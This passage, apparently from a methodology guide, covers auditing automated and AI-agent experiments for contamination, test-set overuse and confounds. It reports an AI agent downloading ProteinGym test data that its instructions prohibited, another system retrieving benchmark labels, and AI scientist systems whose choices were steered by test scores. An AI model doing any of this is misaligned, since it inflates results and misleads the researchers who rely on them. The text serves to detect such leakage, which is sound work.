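In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, which it had introduced in 2024, was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The audit also examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

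OpenAI's finding that models had been exposed to some problems is compatible with the inconclusive result for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The matched controls were meant to measure how much better, on average, models do on the benchmark than on similar bugs, and exposure to some of the 500 problems might raise that difference only slightly. The two audits also tested different models.

The faulty tests, which affect about 82 problems (16% of the benchmark), change how an auditor should interpret a very high score. If a test requires a particular function name that the bug report never mentions, even a capable model will usually fail it unless it has memorized the original fix. Passing such a test can therefore be a sign of contamination, as with the flipped labels in the previous section. It isn't proof, because a model may also produce the right name by following the project's conventions.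 Faulty tests are probably less common among the other 362 problems, since OpenAI picked the 138 because models kept failing them.

### What a contamination audit can establish

Yang, Qin and colleagues also audited nine entries on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents on several public benchmarks. Each entry pairs a benchmark with the agent or agents that run on it. For each entry, the researchers checked whether answers could have reached the agent through training, retrieval during the run, or the pipeline, for example in a prompt.

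They called a route "closed" only if they had complete evidence that it was, and "unknown" if evidence was missing. They called retrieval "open" only if the agent had a search tool or something similar, the prompt contained something it could look up, and they had positive evidence that nothing blocked access.

| Route | Open | Partly open | Closed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
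| Retrieval during the run | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pipeline | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

None of the 27 routes was closed, but an open route only makes leakage possible. The researchers confirmed incidents in four of the nine entries, all through the pipeline. One was historical, and the other three were in the current versions.

The researchers were strict about what counted as an incident. The leaderboard's own repair log records 29 visits to a copy of the GAIA benchmark, but a different agent made them, so the researchers left the GAIA entry they were auditing as "unknown". Some of these judgements are less firm than they look in a table. Before discussing their disagreements, the two raters agreed on all nine training routes but on only four of the nine judgements about incidents.

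It helps auditors to treat "the answers were available", "the model or agent obtained them" and "this raised the score" as separate claims. A web search can support the first claim. In one study, 35 of 40 searches about 20 SWE-bench problems returned a page linked to the problem in the top ten results, and 7 of the 40 led directly to the answer. An auditor needs a trace to show that an agent obtained an answer, and a clean rerun or a good set of controls to show that this raised the score.

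### Searching a trace for downloads and file reads

Retrieval during a run is easier to prove than pretraining contamination, provided the trace exists. Ding and colleagues found that only 38% of 24 AI scientist systems released either their random seeds or their execution traces. An auditor who has a trace can search it as follows:

1. List what the agent shouldn't have seen, such as the names and hashes of the test files, the benchmark's web addresses and known copies of it, and a few distinctive test answers.
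2. Extract every event that brought in data from outside. These include web searches, page visits, and commands such as `curl`, `wget` and `git clone`. Python calls such as `requests.get` and `load_dataset` can also download files.
3. Extract every file read, including `open`, `read_csv` and `cat`, and note any path outside the folder the agent was supposed to use.
4. Compare the events with the list from step 1, and read each match in context.
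5. For each real match, find where the agent saved the data, which scripts later read that file, and which scores depend on them.

A first pass over a text log can be as simple as this:

```
grep -nE "curl|wget|git clone|requests.get|load_dataset" trace.log
grep -nE "open\(|read_csv|cat " trace.log
```

This kind of search only finds what the trace recorded. If the agent ran a script called `prepare.py`, the log may show that command but not the download inside it, so the auditor has to search the scripts too. The network log is a useful second source because it records connections regardless of which program made them. The auditor should also check every unfamiliar web address, since an agent can find the answers on a site that wasn't on the list.

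### The ProteinGym incident

The ProteinGym incident mentioned earlier shows why an auditor has to trace which files the agent used. ProteinGym is a public benchmark for predicting how mutations change what a protein does. Queen and colleagues gave their DiscoveryAgent system measurements for 555,501 mutations and held back another 140,810 for the test. They put no test data in its workspace, but the system had internet access, and ProteinGym's data are online.

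The download happened in the autonomous version of the experiment, in which no scientist chose the hypotheses. DiscoveryAgent's instructions prohibited the download, and the audit agent found it only by tracing stored predictions back to their source. An auditor who searched only the later rounds for downloads would have found none, because by then the system was reading a local file.

Deleting the file would probably not have been enough. DiscoveryAgent writes a summary of its findings after each round and reads it at the start of the next, so conclusions drawn from the test data could have survived in the summary. The researchers went back to the state saved at the end of round 5, which restored both the earlier code and the earlier summary. For the rerun, they blocked known sources of ProteinGym results and restricted the agent's access to files outside its workspace. Later audits found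 no further access to test data in the rest of this run or in a separate run that a scientist steered.

These controls are better than an instruction, but they have gaps. A blocklist misses copies of the data on unlisted sites, and the file controls screen only common kinds of shell command. It is safer to block the whole internet and allow individual sites when the research needs them.

Kosmos, one of the systems that Queen and colleagues compared with their own DiscoveryAgent, also retrieved ProteinGym labels and scores from the internet during its run, so they excluded it from the comparison. They had much less control over Kosmos than over their own system because they used it through its provider's website. Excluding a contaminated score is reasonable, but DiscoveryAgent had a second attempt and Kosmos did not, so the ProteinGym ranking is no evidence that DiscoveryAgent is better than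 Kosmos. On the variable-star task, where both systems had valid results, DiscoveryAgent's lead of 1.1 points was not statistically significant.

### A leak scan with 348 false alarms

Trace searches can also produce many false alarms. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of seven tasks in which a language model must build an agent for a business, such as one that checks invoices. Before allowing any scored run on a task, they searched the files the model could see, the record of its calls and the event log for strings that might indicate it had access to the evaluation data.

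Across the seven tasks, the scan produced 348 hits. A person read them in context and judged that none was a real leak.

The scan had flagged the phrase "ground truth", for instance, a common name for the correct answers in a test. But models building an agent also write their own practice cases, and they call those answers "ground truth" too. A string search matches the phrase regardless of whose answers it refers to. This ambiguity will arise in almost any automated experiment, because an agent that tests its work properly uses the same words as one that has found the hidden test.

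Srivastava and colleagues deliberately tuned the scan to over-trigger. They don't give a reason, but a likely one is that a person was going to read every hit, so a false alarm took only some reading time, whereas a missed leak could have invalidated every score on the task. A narrower search, say for the exact path of the evaluation folder, would have produced fewer hits but missed a copy of the data under another name.

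The 348 false alarms are no evidence that the scan can find a real leak, since there was apparently none to find. Good isolation may be the reason. The evaluation data were never in the model's workspace, and the system that held them started only after that workspace had shut down, so a program left running in the background couldn't reach them. To measure the scan's recall, somebody would have to plant a few leaks and count how many it flagged.

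An auditor who controls the test files can get far fewer false matches by adding a different canary, a random string of 32 characters, to each file and searching the trace for those strings. An agent won't write such a string by coincidence, so any match means that it printed or copied the file. The broad search is still necessary because a script can load a test file and use the labels without printing the line that contains the canary.

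Neither search would show whether the model recognised a task from its pretraining, which is a real possibility in AppSci-Bench because two of its tasks come from an existing public benchmark. Srivastava and colleagues therefore checked separately, also before any scored run, that the model didn't recognise the source.

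## Counting how often the test set was used

A correct split doesn't prevent leakage if an agent scores many versions of its model on the test set and reports the best one. The best score is partly due to luck, and an auditor can estimate how much of it is.

### How much selection inflates a score

Suppose an agent builds *k* versions that are all equally good, with true accuracy *a*, and scores them on *n* test rows. Each measured accuracy is then roughly normally distributed around *a*, with a standard error of

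*s* = √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*)

If the versions' errors are independent, the best score will exceed *a* by an average of

inflation = *m*ₖ × *s*

where *m*ₖ is the expected maximum of *k* draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If Φ(*x*) is the probability that one draw is below *x*, the probability that all *k* are below *x* is Φ(*x*)^*k*. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the largest draw, and its average is

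*m*ₖ = ∫ *x* · *k* Φ(*x*)^(*k* − 1) φ(*x*) d*x*

where φ is the normal density. A computer can evaluate the integral easily. It is 1.54 for *k* = 10, 2.51 for *k* = 100 and 3.24 for *k* = 1,000.

With a true accuracy of 80% and 1,000 test rows, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or 1.26 points. The best of 100 versions will score about 3.2 points too high on average, and the best of 1,000 about 4.1 points too high. The table shows the inflation in points for other test sets at the same true accuracy.

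| Test rows | Standard error | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 6.2 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.26 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 50,000 | 0.18 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The normal approximation overstates the table's figures for 100 test rows by up to about a point. Inflation depends much more on the size of the test set than on the number of versions. With 1,000 test rows, going from 100 versions to 1,000 adds less than a point, but cutting the test set from 1,000 rows to 100 roughly triples the inflation.

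### Similar versions and unequal versions

Independent errors are unrealistic, because all the versions face the same test rows. If the test set happens to contain unusually difficult patients, every version's score falls and none gains an advantage. When each pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, selection can only exploit the part of the luck that the versions don't share, and the inflation shrinks to

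*m*ₖ × *s* × √(1 − ρ)

An auditor can estimate ρ from the share *A* of test rows on which two versions are both right or both wrong:

ρ = 1 − (1 − *A*)/(2*a*(1 − *a*))

Two versions with 80% accuracy and independent errors would match on 68% of the rows. Two versions that differ only in a few settings might match on 92%, which gives a correlation of 0.75 and halves the inflation. The best of 100 such versions would score about 1.6 points too high instead of 3.2. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) argues that models in real research are often this similar, and that this is one reason reusing a test set does less harm than it could in theory.

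The versions may also differ in quality. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of *t*, the top score is inflated by *m*ₖ × *s*²/√(*s*² + *t*²), assuming independent errors. With *t* equal to the standard error of 1.26 points, the top score among 100 versions will be about 4.5 points above the average score, and half of that lead will reflect a real difference in accuracy. Picking the version with the highest score is therefore a sensible way to find a good model, but it is a mistake to report that same score as the model's accuracy.

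### Learning from each score

The formula also assumes that the agent designed all its versions before seeing any scores. In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) note that an experimenter who sees each score before designing the next model can overfit to the test set much more than one who tests all the models in one go.

As an extreme example, suppose a test set has 1,000 rows and two equally common labels, and an agent that sees its scores but never the labels submits 100 sets of random guesses. Each set scores about 50%. The agent reverses every guess in the sets that scored below 50%, so that all the sets are slightly better than chance on these rows, and combines them by majority vote. The combination scores about 60% on this test set but 50% on any other. With 1,000 sets, it scores about 79% on this test set, while the best single set scores only 55%.

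A sensible agent would not submit random guesses, but combining its best-scoring versions into an ensemble is a milder form of the same thing.

### How two AI scientist systems choose what to report

Both systems that Luo and colleagues tested use an internal "reward function" to decide which experiments to pursue. Agent Laboratory's function scores each finished run between 0 and 1, and the system builds on the highest-scoring run. The AI Scientist v2's function compares a group of candidates and picks one. Both functions have access to test results.

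To find out whether the test results influenced the choice, the researchers collected 20 projects from each system and took five candidates from each project that ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. They then copied each group and reversed only the test scores in the copy, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. Each system chose from each group ten times, for 200 trials per condition.

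| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

A system that ignored the test scores would have made about the same choices in both conditions. The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst candidate in almost half of the trials when that candidate had the best test score. Agent Laboratory was less sensitive to the test scores, but they clearly influenced its choices too.

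The reversed groups are artificial, and a human might also hesitate over a candidate that did best in validation and worst on the test, since that pattern can indicate a bug. The experiment also doesn't measure how much either system inflates its published scores. The test set had 10,000 rows, so a single choice among five equally good candidates would add at most about half a point at 80% accuracy. The inflation could grow if the system makes many such choices and builds on the winner each time.

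The AI Scientist v2 wrote its code with OpenAI's o3-mini, now an old model. A newer model wouldn't necessarily help, because the software passes test results to the function that makes the choice. Developers can fix this by removing the test results from that function's input.

### Checking for overuse

An auditor should first count the versions whose test scores reached the agent or its reward function. The count has to come from the trace and the list of runs, including abandoned ones, rather than from the scoring calls in the code, because one line inside a loop may have run 500 times. The auditor should identify test data by row identifiers rather than file names, since an agent can score versions on test rows from a file called `validation.csv`.

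Scripts often print the validation and test accuracy side by side after every run. The auditor should count all of those runs, even if the agent states that it chose by validation accuracy. Each random seed counts as a separate run. If an agent trains 40 versions with five seeds each and reports the best single run, *k* is 200.

The auditor can then compare the possible inflation with the claimed improvement. In the readmission example, adding the doctors' notes raised the share of readmissions caught from 60% to 66%. Suppose the version with notes was the best of 50 and the test set contains 500 patients who were readmitted. The standard error is then about 2.2 points and *m*ₖ is 2.25. Selection alone could add 4.9 points if the errors were independent, or 2.5 points if their correlation were 0.75. The notes may still help, but the six-point figure isn't reliable.

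If the scores of all the runs are available, the auditor can also see how unusual the best one is. Suppose 100 runs on 1,000 test rows average 80%, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. That is no more than chance would produce among equally good versions, so a best score of 83% isn't evidence that the winner is better than the rest. If the standard deviation is instead *v* = 1.8 points, the versions probably do differ. A reasonable estimate of the winner's true accuracy is then

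average + (1 − *s*²/*v*²) × (best score − average)

With a best score of 84.5%, the estimate is about 82.3%. It will be somewhat too low if the versions' errors are correlated, because less of the spread is noise.

The most direct check is to freeze the chosen model and score it once on data that nobody has used, such as records from later patients or rows set aside before the agent started. The new score has its own standard error, so the auditor could easily miss an inflation of two points with 1,000 new rows but would usually detect it with 10,000. The auditor should also rescore the baseline and a few versions that the agent rejected. If all the scores fall by the same amount, the new data are probably harder. If the chosen model's score falls much further than the others, the likely reason is that the agent selected the model using the old test set.

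After this check, the new data have been used too. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and making each one a validation set after a round of use.

### The reusable holdout

A research group can also limit what an agent learns each time it uses the test set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a program called Thresholdout that stands between the analyst and the held-out data:

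1. The analyst submits a model, and the program computes its accuracy on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as one point plus some random noise, the program returns the training accuracy. The analyst learns only that the two are close.
3. If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out accuracy with random noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
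4. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

Only answers that reveal overfitting use up the budget, so an analyst who rarely overfits can ask a huge number of questions. In theory, this number grows exponentially with the number of held-out rows.

One practical problem is that many modern models fit their training data almost perfectly, so a model with 99% accuracy in training and 82% on held-out data would use up budget every time. The program can compare the held-out score with a validation score instead. The guarantee still holds, and then only overfitting to the validation set uses up budget.

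The guarantee also needs a great deal of data. For 1,000 questions, a budget of 10, answers accurate to within five points and a 5% risk of failure, the theorem requires about 69 million held-out rows. Dwork and colleagues chose simple constants over tight ones, so the true requirement is probably much lower, but an auditor can't cite the theorem for a test set of 10,000 rows.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, used a simpler rule that gives a usable guarantee. After each submission, their software told the agent only whether the new model had beaten its previous best. It stopped after 50 submissions or seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the seventh can come after at most (49 choose 6), or about 14 million, different sequences of answers. The agent can therefore end up with at most 14 million different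 models, however cleverly it responds to the answers. With *N* possible models, *n* held-out rows and a probability δ of error, the measured accuracy is within

√(ln(2*N*/δ)/(2*n*))

of the true accuracy. For 5,000 rows, with a total error probability of 5% divided equally among the seven improvements, this is 4.7 points. The same formula gives 1.9 points for a single model that the agent chose without using the held-out data. A tighter calculation for classification reduced the 4.7 points to about 2.5 on one image dataset.

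The limits of 50 and seven have to be set before the run begins. The restriction seems to hurt performance little, since the agents did as well with yes-or-no answers as with full scores on all eight datasets.

### Why reuse did little harm to older benchmarks

People who checked famous benchmarks mostly didn't find the severe overfitting that these warnings would lead one to expect, even though thousands of researchers have reused those benchmarks for years.

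For *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 4% to 10% for a broad range of models. It fell less for newer models, although reuse of the old test set should have affected them most, because their designers had the most feedback from it. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), the same team found that models ranked almost exactly the same on new images as on old ones, and that each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. The researchers attributed the drops to slight differences between the old and new images.

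Kaggle, a company that runs modelling competitions, shows contestants' scores on one part of the test data on a public leaderboard and uses another part for the final ranking. Roelofs and colleagues compared scores on the two parts in more than a hundred competitions and, according to Bertran and colleagues, found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) reports the same for contestants' own validation sets in six forecasting contests. It suggests that the public leaderboard may have helped, because contestants could have seen from a drop in their scores there that they were overfitting.

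This evidence is strong, but it is mostly consistent with the formula. ImageNet has 50,000 evaluation images, so even the best of 1,000 independent models with 80% accuracy would score only about 0.6 points too high. The studies also mainly tested whether better models still ranked higher. Half a point of inflation can leave a ranking unchanged and still account for all of a new method's claimed half-point improvement.

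### Whether agents are different

An agent can try more versions than a person and may focus more narrowly on the score. Older software that automatically searches over a model's settings also optimises directly on a validation score. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) found no overfitting from the search itself in about 60% of runs. In the rest, the overfitting was usually mild, but sometimes bad enough that the default settings would have been better.

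The results for language-model agents depend heavily on who controls the scoring. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested a Meta research agent on 30 past Kaggle competitions. They measured its percentile rank among the human contestants, where 100 is first place. When the agent made its own validation splits and reported its own scores, its rank was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72 hours. When the researchers kept the splits fixed, hid the labels and did the scoring themselves, its rank was 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72 hours.

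They also compared choosing the final solution using the data that had guided the search with choosing it using data the search had not used, and found only a marginal difference. They concluded that the earlier decline came from noisy evaluation, such as lucky splits and bugs in the scoring code, rather than from memorising the data, but warned that true overfitting could still appear with more computing power.

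A lucky split is arguably another way for selection to inflate a score. When every version is scored on the same test rows, much of the luck is shared and cancels out when the versions are compared. If an agent draws a new split for each version, the scores are less correlated and less of the luck cancels out. Fixing the split would therefore help even if the agent never tried to exploit lucky splits.

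Bertran and colleagues ran Claude Opus agents for up to several hundred rounds on each of their eight datasets. The agents could see only scores from the reused data, and those scores stayed close to those on data the agents never used. With yes-or-no answers, the gaps on the five classification datasets ranged from 0.0 to 1.9 points.

The researchers then gave the agents the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. On several tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. The agents began training on the validation data, and in 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unused data.

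To detect this, another agent summarised each strategy in at most 128 tokens, and a fresh agent tried to reproduce the result from the summary and the training data alone. The fresh agent fell short in all 38 overfitted cases and in 6 of the other 64. An auditor could use the same test when no untouched data exist, but only to find gross overfitting. A 10% gap is eight points for a model with a true accuracy of 80%, so an agent whose score was inflated by three or four points would have counted as honest.

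The older findings therefore seem to carry over to agents that see only scores from a large, fixed set of hidden rows, but they don't apply to agents that can read the labels or choose their own splits. They are also less reassuring for small datasets. The image and text datasets in Bertran and colleagues' main experiments had at least 5,000 validation examples, whereas a medical study may have 200 test patients. With 200 patients, the best of 100 independent versions that are each 80% accurate would score about seven points too high, even if the agent followed every other rule.

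## Finding confounds in the data and in the comparison

An agent can split its data correctly, use the test set only once and still report a gain that comes from a confound rather than from the cause it claims. In the data, the confound is usually a nuisance variable, which happens to predict the label but is irrelevant to the claim, such as the hospital that took a scan. In a comparison between two methods, the confound is an unintended difference between the arms (the versions being compared), such as extra tuning for the new method.

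### Two hospitals with different disease rates

Suppose an agent trains a model to detect a disease from the scans of 2,000 patients. Half of them come from hospital A, where 80% have the disease, and half from hospital B, where 20% do. A model that identifies the hospital from the scan and uses nothing else will label every patient at A positive and every patient at B negative. Its labels will be correct for 800 of the 1,000 patients at each hospital, so its accuracy will be 80%.

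Within each hospital, this model gives every patient the same answer, so it can't distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. It would raise 200 false alarms at A and miss 200 sick patients at B. As with the pooled pneumonia scans described earlier, a random test set won't reveal the problem.

Calculating the accuracy separately for each hospital won't reveal it either, since the answer is 80% both times. The AUC is more informative. If a share *p* of the positive cases and a share *n* of the negative cases come from hospital A, ranking patients by hospital alone gives

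AUC = 0.5 + (*p* − *n*)/2

Here *p* is 0.8 and *n* is 0.2, so the pooled AUC is 0.8. Within each hospital, it is only 0.5.

### What the chest X-ray studies found

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) describe the best-known real case, which is very similar, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in an Indiana network. Part of this gap arose because the program that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted a case as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

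The researchers trained a neural network on Mount Sinai and NIH images together. They kept each patient's images on one side of the split, so the split would have passed the usual leakage checks.

| Model | Test images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Neural network | Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| Neural network | NIH only | 0.733 |
| Neural network | Indiana | 0.815 |
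| Ranking by hospital alone | Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.861 |

The network scored much higher on the pooled images than on either hospital's images alone. The pooled AUC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. Judging by the overall pneumonia rates, in about 73% of these pairs the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH. A model can rank all of those pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. The ranking by hospital alone, in the last row, needs no images and takes minutes, but Zech and colleagues ran it only after external review of their analysis.

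When the network was trained to identify the hospital, it did so correctly for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. It relied partly on the metal marker that technicians place in the corner to show left and right, but covering the marker would not have hidden the source. In a sample of NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 regions of the image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

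To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the researchers drew five samples with 10,000 patients from each hospital. The overall rate was always 5%, and the samples differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC on both hospitals | AUC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
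| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

This is strong evidence that the confound inflated the internal score, but weaker evidence that it made the model worse elsewhere, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. In the original experiment, the network trained on both hospitals scored higher on Indiana (0.815) than networks trained on Mount Sinai alone (0.756) or the NIH alone (0.725), although the uncertainty is large. Pooling the data may therefore have been a good decision, even though the pooled score was misleading.

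Early COVID-19 datasets were even more confounded. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a popular type of dataset in which 408 positive images came from publications and websites and all the negative images came from the NIH, so the source predicted the label perfectly. Their models did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain. Models trained on the Spanish images, where positives and negatives came from the same region, also performed much worse on the first dataset.

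They also tested a suspected shortcut directly by swapping the left/right markers between a positive and a negative image. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Of 1,000 random patches of the same size, only 4 had as large an effect when swapped for the negative image, and none did for the positive one. This shows that the model uses the marker, but one pair of images can't show how often the marker decides the answer.

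Testing at another hospital may not expose every shortcut. Suppose men are more likely to test positive at both hospitals. A model that recognises a patient's sex from the X-ray and uses it to predict the test result will still do better than chance at the new hospital, even if it can't detect the disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise both sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals.

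Later work has extended these findings and produced tools for checking datasets. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes detectors for particular image properties, such as sharpness and contrast. These properties distinguished positive from negative cases in COVIDx, a widely used public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. A dataset that passes these checks may still contain shortcuts based on other properties. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) notes that shortcut learning isn't limited to COVID-19 or to one type of network, and that adding more data doesn't necessarily help. For example, data from more patients at the same two hospitals would contain the same confound.

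### Predicting the label from nuisance variables

An auditor can repeat the most useful of these checks on almost any dataset:

1. List variables that shouldn't matter to the claim but might differ between positive and negative cases. For images, these include the hospital, scanner, date and file format. For text, they include its length and source.
2. Fit a simple model that predicts the label from these variables alone, with the same split and measure as the experiment.
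3. Compare its score with chance and with the full model's score. In the pneumonia study, the hospital alone scored 0.361 above chance and the network 0.431, so the hospital could account for up to 84% of the network's advantage.
4. Try to predict each nuisance variable from the features that the full model receives. If this works, the full model can probably use the confound too.
5. Score the full model separately within each hospital, scanner type or other group.

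The within-group scores matter most because a high score in step 3 shows only that a shortcut exists, and the model may have learned a more valid signal instead. If the model's AUC is 0.80 on the pooled data and 0.79 within each hospital, differences between hospitals probably don't explain much of its performance.

The auditor can also create a matched test set in which every group has the same share of positive cases. In the two-hospital example, each hospital has at least 200 positive and 200 negative patients. Keeping 200 of each per hospital leaves 800 of the original 2,000 patients, and the hospital-only model then scores 50%. If the training data is matched too, knowing the hospital no longer helps the model predict the label. In the pneumonia study, the network trained on data with equal pneumonia rates had almost the same AUC on the hospitals it was trained on (0.739) as on Indiana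 (0.732).

Matching is impossible if one source has only positive cases and the other only negative ones, as in the early COVID-19 datasets. Nobody can tell from such data whether a model recognises the disease or the source, so the agent has to find other data.

### Confound regression and its own leak

Researchers who don't want to discard patients sometimes use confound regression, which subtracts the confound's influence from each feature. For a feature *x* and a confound *c*, they fit the line *x* = α + β*c* and replace *x* with what is left over, the residual:

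residual = *x* − (α + β*c*)

As with other preprocessing, they should estimate α and β on the training rows alone and apply the same values to the test rows.

Even a correct split doesn't make confound regression safe. Suppose each patient in the two-hospital example has a feature that is pure noise, such as the result of a coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1. By chance, the average is 0.51 among hospital A's training patients and 0.49 among hospital B's. The regression subtracts each hospital's average:

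| | Original value 0 | Original value 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | −0.51 | 0.49 |
| Hospital B | −0.49 | 0.51 |

Before the "correction", the coin flip contained almost no information about the hospital. Afterward, each of the four values occurs at only one hospital, so a decision tree can use them to identify the hospital and reach 80% accuracy. The test rows have the same four values, so the tree's test accuracy will also be 80%. A logistic regression would gain almost nothing, because it fits a steady trend and the residuals average about zero at both hospitals.

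To check for this, the auditor should try to predict the confound from the residuals, using the same kind of model the experiment uses. If that model succeeds, the subtraction hasn't removed the confound and may have added it to features that didn't contain it before.

### The Same Analysis Approach

Faults like this one are hard to anticipate, because each step looks reasonable by itself. Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017), in *The Same Analysis Approach*, recommend running the complete analysis, unchanged, on data for which the researcher knows what should happen. They suggest three kinds of data:

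- **Design variables.** The researcher replaces the real measurements with one variable of the experimental design at a time. The intended cause should give a strong result, and variables such as the order of the trials should give a result at chance level.
- **Control data.** These are other measurements from the same experiment, such as people's reaction times.
- **Simulated null data.** The researcher repeatedly replaces the measurements with random numbers. At a significance level of 5%, about 5% of these analyses should come out significant.

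Their first example is a small brain-imaging experiment that compares conditions A and B in four runs. People see A first in two runs and B first in the other two, so any effect of order should cancel out. Suppose the conditions make no difference, and the measurement is always 10 in the first trial of a run and 20 in the second.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | A, B | A, B | B, A | B, A |
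| Measurement for A | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Measurement for B | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Both conditions average 15, so a t-test (a standard comparison of two averages) correctly finds no difference. But a classifier tested by leaving out one run at a time gets 0% accuracy, when it should get about 50%. When run 1 is left out, A averages 16.7 in the other three runs and B averages 13.3, so the classifier learns that higher values mean A. In run 1, A is 10 and B is 20, so it mislabels both. The same thing happens when each of the other runs is left out.

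A researcher might look for an explanation by running a t-test on the reaction times. If these also depend only on trial order, the t-test will find nothing, because the problem doesn't affect it. The original classifier gets 0% accuracy on the same reaction times. It also gets 0% on the trial number, which identifies trial order as the likely cause. As expected, it gets 100% on the condition itself, 50% on the run number, and an average of about 50% on random numbers.

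To fix the problem, the researcher can leave out two runs at a time, one with each order. The analysis of the trial number then gives exactly 50%. Choosing the order at random in each run works less well, because it gives 50% only on average, and a single experiment would give 0%, 75% or 100%. For the same reason, shuffling the labels within each run could miss this fault if the auditor looks only at the average score.

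The second example used real scans from 17 people who pressed a button with the left or right hand. The analysis appeared to find information about the choice of hand across the whole brain within two seconds, which is too soon for this kind of scan to show a response. When Görgen and colleagues ran the same analysis on 10,000 sets of random numbers, 33% of the results were significant.

This happened because each run had 12 left presses and only 3 right ones, and the researchers averaged the measurements for each hand before classifying them. An average of 3 noisy values varies twice as much as an average of 12. Even a linear classifier can exploit this difference, although the two hands have the same average. With equal numbers of presses, the share of significant results fell to 5.4%, and the implausibly early effects largely disappeared from the real scans.

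The approach suits automated experiments because an agent can easily rerun its own pipeline, and it can run it on the design variables and on random numbers before it has any real data. For the confound regression in the previous example, the auditor would replace the features with random coin flips and keep the real labels and hospitals. If the accuracy were 80%, the auditor would know that something was wrong.

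These tests can miss confounds that nobody thought to include, and random numbers can't reveal a confound that exists only in the real measurements. An auditor who runs dozens of tests should also expect a few to fail by chance. Görgen and colleagues suggest applying the usual 5% threshold to the few most plausible confounds and a stricter one to the rest.

### Control tasks for probes

Researchers who study how language models work often use probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. A probe might be able to predict whether each word is a noun or a verb because the model represents parts of speech, or because the probe learned the answers itself, so the probe's capacity to learn is a confound.

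Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a second task with random answers. The researcher assigns each word a random label and keeps it the same wherever the word appears, in both the training and test data. "Dog" might always be category 7 and "run" always category 2. The language model can't have learned these arbitrary categories, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word goes with which label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity:

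selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a large probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on the random labels, while a simpler one scores 96% and 70%. The simpler probe has a selectivity of 26 points, compared with 5 for the large one, so its result is much better evidence about the language model despite the slightly lower accuracy.

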